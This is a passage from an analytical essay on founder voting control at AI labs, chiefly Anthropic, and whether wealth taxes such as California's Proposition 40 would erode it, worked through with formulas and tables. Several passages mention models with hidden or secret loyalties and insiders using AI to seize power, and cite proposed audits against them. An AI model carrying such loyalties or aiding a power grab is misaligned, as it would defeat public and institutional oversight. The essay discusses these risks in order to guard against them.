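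Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

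This is weak evidence that Anthropic's founders want to give power away. Amodei denied it, the main claim concerned some of his employees, and Wang and Altman work for competitors. A critic of founder control should worry instead that so few people can decide whether to do so. A lab partly decides this whenever it chooses which tasks its models will do and when they need a person's approval. Amodei's distinction may also be hard to maintain. An AI that drafts a government's rules, ranks its benefit claims and plans its budget is only completing tasks, but those tasks make up a good part of governing.

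### Why founder control may get worse with time

Company lawyers have a more ordinary objection to founder control. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argued that extra votes with no expiry date become harder to justify as a company ages, even if they made sense when it went public.

The best person to lead a young company may not remain so as markets change and the founder ages. Bebchuk and Kastiel pointed to Snap, whose two founders were in their twenties when it went public in 2017 and could expect to control it for half a century. They also discussed Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties while lawyers fought over his mental capacity. When a founder dies, control can pass to heirs who have shown no talent for the business. This danger is smaller at Anthropic, where Lichtenberg reported that the Class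 F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders remain. Accounts differ on whether named successors count towards the three. But a founder's expertise may go out of date much sooner in AI.

Founders also tend to reduce their economic stake while keeping their votes, so they bear less of the cost of their own mistakes. Suppose that giving up control would raise the company's value by G, and that the founders value control at B, whether they enjoy the power or believe in the mission. If they own a fraction s of the company, they gain financially from giving up control only if

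s × G > B.

Suppose ending founder control would raise Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value by 5%, or $75 billion. The seven founders' gain would depend on how many shares they had kept. They have pledged to give away 80%, and Lichtenberg reported that a co-founder can keep a say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98%.

| Shares the founders keep | Their joint economic stake | Their joint gain |
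|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3% | $7 billion |
| 20% | 1.9% | $1.4 billion |
| 2% | 0.19% | $140 million |

In the last row, each founder gains about $20 million, which may be too little to persuade anyone to give up control of one of the world's most powerful companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Amodei's pre-IPO stake at about 2%, among the lowest for any founder-chief executive taking a company public in recent decades.

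At a mission-driven lab, however, founders with a smaller stake also lose less money by being cautious. If Anthropic delayed a model and lost $75 billion of value, the founders would lose $7 billion today but $1.4 billion after their gifts. Money therefore influences their decisions less as their stake shrinks. This is reassuring if they care about safety, but alarming if they want power, because financial losses would do less to deter them.

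Most of the founders' votes at Anthropic come from a separate share, so a wealth tax would reduce their stake but leave their control mostly intact. That would widen the gap between ownership and control that Bebchuk and Kastiel criticized.

The obvious counterargument is Ritter's finding that multi-class technology companies outperformed similar stocks, but it covers only the first three years after going public. Bebchuk and Kastiel accepted that founder control can be valuable early on. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, in *The Life-Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, followed companies for longer and found that multi-class companies start with a higher valuation than comparable single-class ones but on average lose that advantage within about six to nine years. Both results are consistent with founder control helping at first and becoming a burden later. Because they measure shareholder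 returns and valuations, they don't show whether founders used their power safely.

### Wealth as power, and Bostrom's alternative

The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman object to extreme wealth whether or not it comes with votes in a company. In *The Triumph of Injustice* (2019), they argued that extreme wealth is itself a form of power, because a very rich person can influence elections, laws and public debate. In the New York Times that year, they compared very high tax rates at the top with a carbon tax, which is meant to reduce emissions, not to raise revenue. By that standard, a tax that shrinks the largest fortunes succeeds even if it eventually raises little money.

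A fortune that earns 7% a year would still double in about 15 years under a 2% annual wealth tax, while a 10% tax would halve it in about 18. Saez and Zucman have discussed rates of around 10% on billionaires for this reason. Someone who supports a 2% tax because wealth is power should expect it to slow the growth of that power without reversing it.

The argument that founder control concentrates power also applies to philanthropy. An Anthropic founder who gives away 80% of a $19.9 billion holding chooses where about $16 billion goes, whereas elected legislators decide how to spend tax revenue. Anthropic has also placed 846.8 million non-voting shares in its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, more than many governments spend in a year. Voters have little say in how this money is used, though it may do a great deal of good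 and a founder may choose better than a legislature would.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different way to spread ownership. Private companies would develop artificial general intelligence under rules set by the host government, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. He compared this with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and an international laboratory like CERN. Open investment would give many more people a stake in the outcome, and could build on existing company and property law.

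Bostrom's open investment proposal is compatible with higher taxes on the largest gains, if they stay well below confiscation. A tax that made founders sell shares to the public would move a lab partway towards the ownership he described. It would also let in foreign investors, which Bostrom wanted and opponents of the tax fear. Critics have objected that open investment would legitimize an enormous windfall for founders and early investors, including people they blame for making AI more dangerous. That objection seems to be a reason to combine open investment with a tax.

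Owning shares in a lab can give someone almost no control over it. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in Anthropic, but the company warned in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Even if those shares carried more power, control would still be far from democratic, because the richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of all household-owned stock, according to Federal Reserve estimates.

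### Would investors be a better check?

Opponents of the tax can reply that investors aren't accountable to the public either. Index fund managers are as unelected as Anthropic's founders, and they mostly answer to clients who want returns. If the complaint is that a few unelected people control powerful AI, moving votes from founders to large funds only replaces them with a few other unelected people.

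Another advantage of dispersed ownership is that thousands of investors can't easily plot together. A large fund also has a financial reason to oppose a coup, because it owns a slice of the whole economy and would lose heavily if someone overthrew the government. Investors would be much less useful for restraining dangerous but profitable behaviour by the company than for restraining a founder's personal ambition. If a lab lobbies to weaken safety laws, or releases a risky model that sells well, its shareholders may be pleased until something goes wrong.

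Another reply is that control by seven people is safer than control by one. An Anthropic founder who wanted to misuse the Class F votes would need three others to agree. If each founder had an independent 20% chance of backing a terrible plan, the chance that at least four backed it would be about 3%. If all seven always agreed, that chance would be 20%.

Anthropic's seven founders are presumably only a partial check on one another, since they left OpenAI together to start the company and two of them are siblings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names one of the siblings, Daniela Amodei, as chairperson of the board. Sharing the vote is a considerable improvement on Meta, where Zuckerberg needs nobody's agreement. But it offers little protection against the misuse that Davidson and colleagues described, because no one needs a shareholder vote to misuse a model inside the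 company.

### How far the trust restrains Anthropic's founders

The founders' best answer is that the Long-Term Benefit Trust already restrains them. How much protection it gives depends on who the trustees are, whether they use their power, and who can overrule them.

The founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees have since chosen their own successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement might help preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

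Anthropic's filing describes a trust with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Two of its original trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had backgrounds in AI safety, but both had left by spring 2024. In mid-2026 the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston wrote that the remaining trustees seemed well suited to dealing with foreign policy and economic disruption, but less so to dealing with the danger of losing control of AI. He noted that one of them, Ben Bernanke, had endorsed a book warning about that danger. The physicist Christopher Stubbs has since joined, but in October Mowshowitz still thought the trust looked like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

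That may be less of a weakness if the danger is a founder who abuses power. A former central banker and a national security specialist probably know more than most AI researchers about keeping institutions independent of powerful people. They would still need technical help to find out whether a model had a hidden loyalty.

The trust has also been slow to use its power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down on May 22, and his seat was still empty on October 7, when loops described the board. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for more than four months he had the casting vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control. The trust could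 have changed this by filling the seat.

Outsiders could not be sure which directors the trust had chosen. loops inferred by elimination that it had appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Kingston thought it more likely that the company was counting Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's directors when it announced that they held a majority on the board. If he was right, the majority meant to restrain the founders included a founder.

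Even a full board might learn of a dangerous decision too late. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to refer decisions such as whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, according to KSL. The earlier charter also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but that would not help against an insider who misused a model without transferring it.

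#### Who can overrule it

Critics used to worry mainly that investors could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote about Ben & Jerry's with Idan Reiter, saw the investors' power as an advantage. Before the flotation, he told Gioino that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove its directors. He argued that trustees who know this will push the company in their preferred direction but won't go too far.

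Fried wanted to protect investors from the trust, but the trust can protect the public from the founders only if they can't remove it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's new structure as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees agree. Needing that agreement constrains the founders, because they don't hold the special shares that employees vote. But employees depend on the company's leaders for their jobs, and OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board. If AI later replaces many of Anthropic's staff, the founders might need to persuade far fewer people.

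OpenAI's restraints have different weaknesses. Stokel-Walker reported that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But Altman, or someone designated to take his place, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. One exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board. Another is Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and can observe the company's board but not vote on it.

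### Courts, time limits and regulation

The courts offer little protection to anyone who isn't a shareholder. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties if they own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For an unlisted company the threshold is 2%, which would be $30 billion at Anthropic's offer price. Listing therefore lowered Anthropic's threshold to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares, and many pension funds could now sue. They would rarely win, because the law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Anthropic and its large, long-standing shareholders can also enforce the trust's agreement, but users and the public can't.

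Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that a founder's extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them. A law could apply this limit to Anthropic's Class F share, which has no fixed expiry date. The founders wouldn't have to sell anything, and the limit would end voting power that a wealth tax would barely reduce. However, it would raise no money, and ten years may be too long if the greatest danger comes sooner. Once the extra votes expired, ordinary shareholders would decide the general vote, which is the outcome opponents of the tax fear.

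Davidson and colleagues recommended measures that deal with access to AI directly. Labs would prohibit anyone, including their own leaders, from using their models to seize power, and would let outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties. They would also share their most powerful systems with several other parties, so that no small group had exclusive use. Governments would oversee the labs more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. California took a modest step in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI and protects employees who raise concerns.

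These measures could work whether a chief executive owned half the company or none of it, so they address the danger of a coup much better than a wealth tax does. They wouldn't satisfy Saez and Zucman, because they leave the founders' fortunes untouched. They would also give governments more influence over the labs, and governments may abuse AI too. Heads of state are among the potential plotters in Davidson and colleagues' account, and Amodei placed several kinds of government above AI companies on his list.

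## Whether paying the tax would cost founders their votes

A founder who pays a wealth tax for twenty years could lose a voting majority in the first year or keep it throughout, depending on how many votes the founder's shares carry and whether the founder can raise the cash without selling them. Opponents of the tax fear that it would weaken founders' control of AI labs, and some supporters hope that it would, but both may be wrong about how fast this would happen.

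### How many shares a founder would sell

Suppose a founder's whole fortune consists of shares in one company, which cost the founder almost nothing. Each year the founder owes a fraction t of their value in wealth tax, and pays capital gains tax at rate g on any shares they sell. Selling a fraction f of the holding brings in f × (1 − g) of its value after gains tax, so to cover the wealth tax the founder has to sell

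f = t / (1 − g)

of the holding every year. A founder who starts with a fraction s of the company still has s × (1 − f)^n of it after n years.

Under a 2% wealth tax, the founder sells 2% of the holding each year if there is no gains tax, and about 3.2% if gains tax takes 37%. The 37% rate matches the totals Walczak calculated for the Tax Foundation in *The Proposed California Wealth Tax Is Far Higher than 5 Percent*.

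| Wealth tax | Holding left, no gains tax | Holding left, 37% gains tax |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year, after 10 years | 82% | 72% |
| 2% a year, after 20 years | 67% | 52% |
| 5% once | 95% | 92% |

About 30% of the shares sold over twenty years go to pay capital gains tax. This tax is an extra cost for a founder who never meant to sell. American law eliminates the taxable gain when an owner dies, so a founder who kept every share for life would never have paid it.

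The share price cancels out of the formula, but if the price falls between the valuation date and the sale, the owner has to sell more shares to pay the tax. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 on their third (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). If the tax office valued a holding at $97.17 a share and its owner sold at $87.64, the owner would have to sell 11% more shares than if the price had held.

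The formula also assumes the company's total number of shares stays constant. Large, profitable companies often buy back their own shares, which raises the percentage that the remaining shareholders own. If a company bought back 2% of its shares each year, the stake of a founder who sold 3.2% of their shares a year would shrink by only about 1.2% a year.

AI labs that need money issue new shares, which dilutes their founders. When Anthropic went public, it issued about 1.4 billion new shares, bringing the total to roughly 18 billion. This reduced the founders' percentage stakes by nearly 8%, about as much as if they had sold shares for two and a half years to pay a 2% wealth tax and the capital gains tax on those sales.

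### How many votes go with the shares

With one vote per share, a founder's votes fall as fast as their stake, so a founder with 51% loses the guaranteed majority at the first payment. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, also has one vote per share, and Walczak put both his stake and his votes at 3.8%. Because Huang already lacks a majority, a wealth tax would make little difference to whether he runs the company.

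Ten-vote shares that drop to one vote on sale slow the loss. For every 10s votes the founder casts, everyone else casts 1 − s, so the founder's share of the vote is

10s / (1 + 9s).

A founder has more than half the votes if s, the founder's ownership share, is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. According to Walczak, Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.6% of Meta and casts 61.0% of the votes, which is almost exactly what the formula gives.

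A founder with 12% of such a company starts with 57.7% of the votes. Under a 2% annual tax, the founder would lose the majority at the fourteenth payment, or at the ninth if they also owed gains tax. Zuckerberg, who has a slightly larger stake, would keep his majority until about the twentieth payment, or about the thirteenth with gains tax. The loss of a founder's majority in year nine should concern opponents less if they think the dangerous period for AI is the next five years.

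Founders can keep voting control much longer if they also own non-voting shares and sell those first, because those sales don't reduce their votes. In 2014 Google gave every shareholder, including the founders, one non-voting share for each share they already owned. Walczak estimated that Larry Page and Sergey Brin together own 11.3% of Alphabet and cast 52.3% of the votes. They would lose that majority if they sold about 8% of their ten-vote shares, which would take under three years if they sold only those shares to pay a 2% wealth tax and the capital gains tax on the sales.

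The table below compares three founders who each own 12% of a company, sell shares to pay a wealth tax, and owe 37% tax on their gains. In the company with non-voting shares, half of each shareholder's shares, including the founder's, have no votes.

| Founder's shares | Votes at the start | After 10 years at 2% | After 20 years at 2% | After a single 5% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 12% | 8.7% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
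| Ten votes each | 57.7% | 48.8% | 40.2% | 55.4% |
| Half with ten votes, half with none | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% |

The founder with non-voting shares could make 21 annual payments before having to sell any voting shares. None of the three founders would lose a majority to a one-off 5% tax, because each either never had a majority or has enough votes to keep it after paying.

Creating non-voting shares isn't always easy. Facebook, now Meta, proposed them in 2016 so that Zuckerberg could fund his philanthropy without giving up control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan the following year. By then the share price had risen so much that Zuckerberg expected to pay for the gifts and keep control for at least twenty years without the new shares. A founder facing a wealth tax wouldn't get the same relief from a rising share price, because the tax bill would rise with it.

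### The minimum holding at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders went further and separated most of their votes from their shares. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve the special class. Palantir, the data-analysis company, gives its three founders just under half the votes as long as they jointly keep a minimum number of shares. Under this kind of structure, a tax threatens control only if it reduces the founders' holdings to the minimum.

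Anthropic's minimum applies to each founder. Lichtenberg's finding that a founder can give away 98% and keep a say over the Class F share implies a floor of about 2% of their shares. For someone with 240 million shares, that is about 4.8 million, worth roughly $400 million at the offer price. If the same floor applies to sales as well as gifts, a founder who paid a wealth tax entirely from these shares would take this long to reach it:

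| Annual wealth tax | Starting from the full holding | Starting after giving away 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, no gains tax | 194 years | 114 years |
| 2%, 37% gains tax | 121 years | 71 years |
| 5%, no gains tax | 76 years | 45 years |
| 5%, 37% gains tax | 47 years | 28 years |

A founder would reach the floor within a normal career only at much higher tax rates. At 10%, a rate Saez and Zucman have discussed for billionaires, a founder who also paid gains tax would reach it in about 23 years, or 13 after the gift.

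These figures ignore the threshold, which could keep a founder from reaching the floor. If the tax applies only to wealth above $1 billion, a founder with no other assets stops owing it once their shares are worth less than that. At $83 a share, that happens at about 12 million shares, well above the 4.8 million floor. A founder at the floor would owe tax only if the price were above about $208. The price could easily rise that much over several decades, but the founder would also be much richer by then and more likely to have other assets to sell. With a lower threshold, such as the $50 million in Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal, the founder would still owe tax at the floor.

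Having seven founders gives less protection against a wealth tax than against illness or resignation. Members leave for those reasons at different times, and successors may be able to replace them. But the founders own almost equal stakes, so if they all paid the same tax by selling shares, they would approach the floor together.

The tax would mainly reduce the votes that come with the founders' ordinary Class A shares. About a third of Anthropic's stock belongs to Amazon, Google and the company's own Public Benefit Fund, and none of that stock carries votes on general matters. The founders' 9% of the company is therefore about 14% of Class A, which gives them about 7% of the general vote on top of the 50.1% from Class F. After twenty years of a 2% tax plus gains tax, their total vote would fall from about 57% to about 54%. Ben Mann, who is outside Founder LLC, would lose voting power at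 the ordinary rate.

The founders' own giving pledges would reduce their stakes much faster than the tax would. Giving away 80% of a holding shrinks it as much as fifty years of a 2% wealth tax plus gains tax. The filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, Canelakes reported, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. A founder who changed their mind would keep a larger stake and owe more tax, but the Class F vote would be the same either way.

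#### Votes on shares that charities own

A founder can give shares away and still vote them through a proxy, which is an authority to vote someone else's shares. The owner can usually withdraw a proxy, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable ones among the documents Anthropic filed with its prospectus. They let Dario Amodei vote shares owned by two charities, which can't take the votes back. Delaware law enforces an irrevocable proxy only while its holder has a sufficient interest in the shares or in the company.

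A founder who gives away shares but keeps a proxy to vote them could lower their tax bill without losing power, unless the tax law took voting control into account. The founder would lose the votes on any shares sold to pay the tax, because people who buy on the stock exchange don't give the seller a proxy. A founder who wants to keep control therefore has a reason to give shares to a friendly charity before the valuation date.

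These extra votes matter little at Anthropic because of the Class F share. They could decide a close vote at a company with ordinary shares, and agreements between founders can have a larger effect. Walczak reported that Tony Xu, chief executive of DoorDash, owned 2.6% of the company and controlled 57.6% of the votes. His own shares carry 20 votes each, but they alone would give him only about a third of the total. Much of the rest of his voting power comes from an agreement that lets him vote his co-founders' shares.

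### Paying without selling

These calculations all assume that the founder pays by selling shares. Founders of AI companies can raise the money in several other ways, though each has a limit.

Owners of mature companies can pay a wealth tax out of dividends. A founder who owed 37% tax on dividends would need the company to pay out about 3.2% of its value each year to cover a 2% wealth tax. For Anthropic, that would be $48 billion, or about 70% of its annual revenue if every quarter matched the $16.8 billion it took in during the third quarter of 2026. About nine-tenths of the money would go to other shareholders, most of whom would owe no wealth tax. Mowshowitz says there will be no dividends in any case.

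Raising the founders' pay would be cheaper for the company, because only they would get the money. Income tax takes roughly half of a very high salary in California, so Anthropic would have to pay its seven founders more than $5 billion a year to cover their combined $2.6 billion bill from a 2% wealth tax. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion.

A company can also pay its founders in new shares, which shifts some of the loss of voting power to other shareholders. In 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a very large stock award for Elon Musk, who had said he wanted more voting power. A board that thinks its founder is indispensable may make a similar award if the founder has to sell shares to pay the tax.

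#### Loans

Founders who borrow against their shares to pay the tax keep their votes and avoid the gains tax. Suppose a founder borrows the full 2% tax every year at 6% interest, lets the interest build up, and deducts the debt from their taxable wealth. If the shares rise by 8% a year, the loan grows to about 17% of their value after ten years and 28% after twenty. If the share price stays flat, the loan reaches about 24% after ten years and 59% after twenty.

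The main danger is a crash in the share price. If the price halved after ten good years, the loan would jump from 17% of the shares' value to 34%. The lender might then demand more security or sell some of the shares at the reduced price, in which case the founder would lose votes. Companies sometimes limit such borrowing for this reason. Tesla has capped Musk's loans at a quarter of the value of the shares he pledges.

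A founder of a listed company could therefore borrow to pay a one-off 5% tax, or several years of a 2% tax, with little danger of losing control. Borrowing for decades is a gamble on the share price, and would be a worse one for the founder of a young private lab, because lenders don't like security they can't quickly sell.

#### Deferral

A tax law can reduce forced sales by letting people delay payment. Walczak explained that under California's proposed one-off tax, a taxpayer could spread the 5% over five annual instalments and pay a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance. The charges would total 0.75% of the taxable wealth, bringing the full cost to 5.75%. A founder who waits sells fewer shares if they rise by more than 7.5% a year, but more if they fall, because the bill is still based on their value at the end of 2026.

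The proposal also includes deferral accounts, mainly for people whose wealth is hard to sell. An account holder would pay the tax when they took money out of the asset or transferred it, so a founder could keep their votes for years before paying. The state would share in any later gain or loss. Walczak, who opposes the tax, criticized the accounts for binding founders to California long after they had moved away. He also noted that the accounts are available only to people whose tax bill exceeds the total value of their publicly traded assets.

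That condition would exclude Anthropic's founders, because their listed shares are worth many times the tax. A founder of a private lab who owns little else would qualify, but the bill in the account could be very large if California taxed voting power as if it were ownership.

Anthropic's founders have a more immediate cash problem. According to Canelakes, they have agreed to limits on selling their shares for up to 365 days after November 18, 2026, and can sell a portion only after about 180 days. California's proposal set the first payment for April 2027, about a month before they could sell any shares. A 5% tax on a $19.9 billion holding is nearly $1 billion, so the first of five instalments would be about $200 million.

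A founder without that much cash would have to borrow it, and agreements of this kind commonly restrict pledging shares as well as selling them. Existing shareholders did sell about $2 billion of stock in the flotation, according to Zinner, but that is little more than the seven founders' first instalments would total. The tax could leave a founder badly short of cash for a few months while barely affecting control of the company.

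### How Norwegian owners have paid

Norway has taxed wealth since 1892, and its records show how business owners have responded. The top rate is about 1.1%, and the law counts shares at 80% of their value, so the tax on a large holding in a listed company is just under 0.9% a year. An owner who pays it from dividends also owes nearly 38% tax on those dividends. By the earlier formula, the company has to pay out about 1.4% of its value each year to cover both taxes.

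*Shareholder Illiquidity and Firm Behavior* (2019), by Janis Berzins, Øyvind Bøhren and Bogdan Stacescu, studies how private Norwegian companies respond when their controlling owners' tax bills rise. It looks at increases that had nothing to do with the company, such as those caused by a higher official value for the owner's home. Simply comparing owners who pay more tax with owners who pay less would be misleading, because owners of successful companies are richer and so owe more. After such an increase, companies paid out more to their owners, kept less cash, invested less and grew more slowly.

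These owners mostly raised the money from their companies rather than by giving up control. If founders of AI labs did the same, they would keep their votes, but their labs would have less to spend on everything, including safety. An opponent of the tax could object to that loss of funding, but this would be a separate argument from the one about control, and it would apply even if the founder's majority were secure.

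Marie Bjørneby, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed reached a more favourable conclusion in *An Imperfect Wealth Tax and Employment in Closely Held Firms* (2023). They linked owners' tax records to employment in the companies they controlled, and used tax reforms that changed some owners' bills more than others'. They found no evidence that the tax destroyed jobs. If anything, companies whose owners faced a higher tax later employed more people.

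The likely reason is that Norway values unlisted companies imperfectly. It relies largely on their accounts, which leave out much of what a growing business is worth, such as its reputation and the skill of its staff. An owner can therefore reduce their tax by moving money from a bank account into the company. This can increase investment in the company, even though the need for cash to pay the tax tends to reduce it. The two studies also measured different things, so both could be right.

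Neither study tested whether founders lose control of high-growth companies. Most of the companies were small, and many could pay dividends from their profits. An AI lab may be worth billions on paper while losing money every year, so its founders can't use dividends to pay the tax as a typical Norwegian owner does. The advantage that Bjørneby and colleagues described would also disappear under a tax that valued shares at the price from the latest funding round. The Norwegian evidence is good reason to doubt that owners automatically respond to a wealth tax by selling shares, but it is much less informative about owners whose companies have no cash to give them.

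### Where founders could still lose control

The founders with most to fear are those of young private labs who hold ordinary shares and have no right to defer. Two founders with 60% of such a lab between them would lose their majority at the sixth annual payment of a 2% tax with gains tax. They may also have to sell for less than the value on which they pay tax. If buyers demand a discount d, the fraction sold each year becomes

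t / ((1 − g) × (1 − d)).

A 30% discount raises it from 3.2% to 4.5%, and the founders lose their majority at the fourth payment.

Shares in a private company are likely to sell at a discount because they are hard to sell. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported that most start-ups require the board's approval before anyone transfers common stock. The company or its investors often also have a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares on the terms an outsider has offered. Before it went public, Anthropic warned that it wouldn't recognize transfers it hadn't approved, and named eight trading platforms. Restrictions like these help a lab keep out an unwelcome buyer, but they also mean founders can't count on raising cash by a tax deadline. If founders paid the tax in shares, they wouldn't need to find a buyer, but they would still lose votes.

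However, many founders of private AI companies have some protection. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's guide to how investors finance AI start-ups, lists shares with ten votes each among the terms founders commonly negotiate. If both founders in the example had such shares, their 60% of the shares would carry about 94% of the votes, and a 2% tax plus gains tax would take nearly sixty years to end their voting majority.

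Some founders also negotiate the right to choose most of the board. Goodwin noted that these rights can continue after a founder gives up their job at the company. If the rights don't depend on a minimum shareholding either, a founder could sell shares every year to pay the tax and still choose most of the board, which hires and fires the chief executive. Founders who lack such terms probably have weaker prospects or fewer offers.

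For those founders, raising money is usually a bigger threat to control than the tax. A single funding round that gave new investors 20% of the company would cut the two founders' stake from 60% to 48%, about as much as seven years of a 2% wealth tax plus capital gains tax. Anthropic raised well over $100 billion, and its seven founders ended up with about 9% of the company together. A lab that has to raise money for computing power on that scale will usually dilute an ordinary majority long before a wealth tax does.

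The tax is more likely to determine whether a founder keeps majority control if the founder needs little new capital, has a bare majority in ordinary shares, and owes the money before anyone will buy the shares or lend against them. Letting such founders pay with interest when they sell would protect their votes, but the government would have to wait for its revenue and might get less if the lab failed.

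## California's Proposition 40 and the taxing of voting power

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, which would have charged the state's billionaires a one-off tax of 5% of their net worth. That rate was too low to end most founders' voting majorities. Some founders still said the tax would make them lose their companies, and the argument about control was mostly about one clause, which could have led California to tax a founder's votes as if they were shares.

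### What the measure would have taxed

A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, sponsored the measure to make up for federal cuts to health funding. The union expected it to raise about $100 billion from roughly 200 taxpayers. According to the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, the measure covered anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026, and valued their wealth as of December 31, 2026. It excluded most pensions and directly owned real estate. Taxpayers could spread the payment over five years for an extra charge.

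The tax applied to a person's whole fortune, not just the part above a threshold. The rate rose from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion, so a person whose wealth grew from $1 billion to $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million more.

Founders would also have struggled to reduce the tax through charity. Under the measure, a pledge would have reduced the donor's net worth only if the charity could legally enforce it and the donor had made it by October 15, 2025. The Anthropic founders can revoke their pledges, so those would not have counted. Large gifts after that date also appear to have stayed in the giver's taxable wealth, so donating shares just before the valuation date would probably not have helped either.

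### Counting votes as ownership

The disputed clause applied to business interests that are not publicly traded. If an interest carried votes, the owner's percentage of the business "shall be presumed to be not less than" their percentage of the votes. Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of a company's value and casts a fraction v of its votes. If the state values the company at its market price, the tax takes

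5% × v / s

of what the founder actually owns. With one vote per share, that is 5%.

Garry Tan of Y Combinator made the clause famous in January with the example of a founder who has 3% of a company's value and 30% of its votes (Ma, 2026, *As billionaires debate California's wealth tax, a tech investor suggests other ways*). For that founder, the formula gives a rate of 50%. *The architects of California's wealth tax idea want to clarify some things* (Sosa, 2026) links Tan's claim that the tax could take up to half of some fortunes to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. But by Walczak's figures, the two together own 11.3% of Alphabet and hold 52.3% of its votes, which gives a rate of about 23%.

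Walczak's and Tan's results differ mainly because they use different figures for each founder's stake. Walczak gives each founder about 26% of the votes, close to Tan's 30%, but 5% to 6% of Alphabet's value instead of 3%. Tan probably counted only the ten-vote shares. About half of what Page and Brin own is non-voting stock, so each man's ten-vote shares are worth a little under 3% of Alphabet. The tax could therefore have equaled nearly half the value of those shares, but about a quarter of the value of all their Alphabet stock. The quarter is the better measure of what they stood to lose, though both had reportedly left California before the residency date.

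The rates below come from Walczak's estimates, which assume that the clause applied to high-vote shares in listed companies.

| Founder | Share of value | Share of votes | Wealth tax as share of holding | With capital gains tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Xu, DoorDash | 2.6% | 57.6% | 109% | 173% |
| Larry Page, Alphabet | 5.4% | 27.1% | 25% | 40% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 13.6% | 61.0% | 22% | 36% |
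| Sergey Brin, Alphabet | 5.8% | 25.2% | 22% | 34% |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 3.8% | 3.8% | 5% | 8% |

The clause could have determined whether Zuckerberg kept his voting majority. If California had taxed him on the market price of his shares, he would have had to sell about 8% of them, leaving him with about 59% of the votes. If it had taxed him on his voting power, he would have had to sell about 36%, leaving him with about 49%.

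These rates may be too high even if the clause did apply. For a business without a market price, the drafters' default valuation was book value (roughly, assets minus debts) plus 7.5 times average annual profit. If investors value a company at $100 billion, and it has a book value of $20 billion and average annual profits of $3 billion, the default formula values it at $42.5 billion. A founder with 10% of the value and half the votes would then owe about $1.1 billion. That is 11% of a stake that investors value at $10 billion, compared with 25% under the simple ratio.

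However, the measure barred any valuation below the price in a funding round or "other sale of equity" during the previous two years, unless the taxpayer had strong evidence that that price was too high. It did not settle whether ordinary stock-market trades count as sales of equity. If they do, the market price applies after all.

### What the drafters meant and what they wrote

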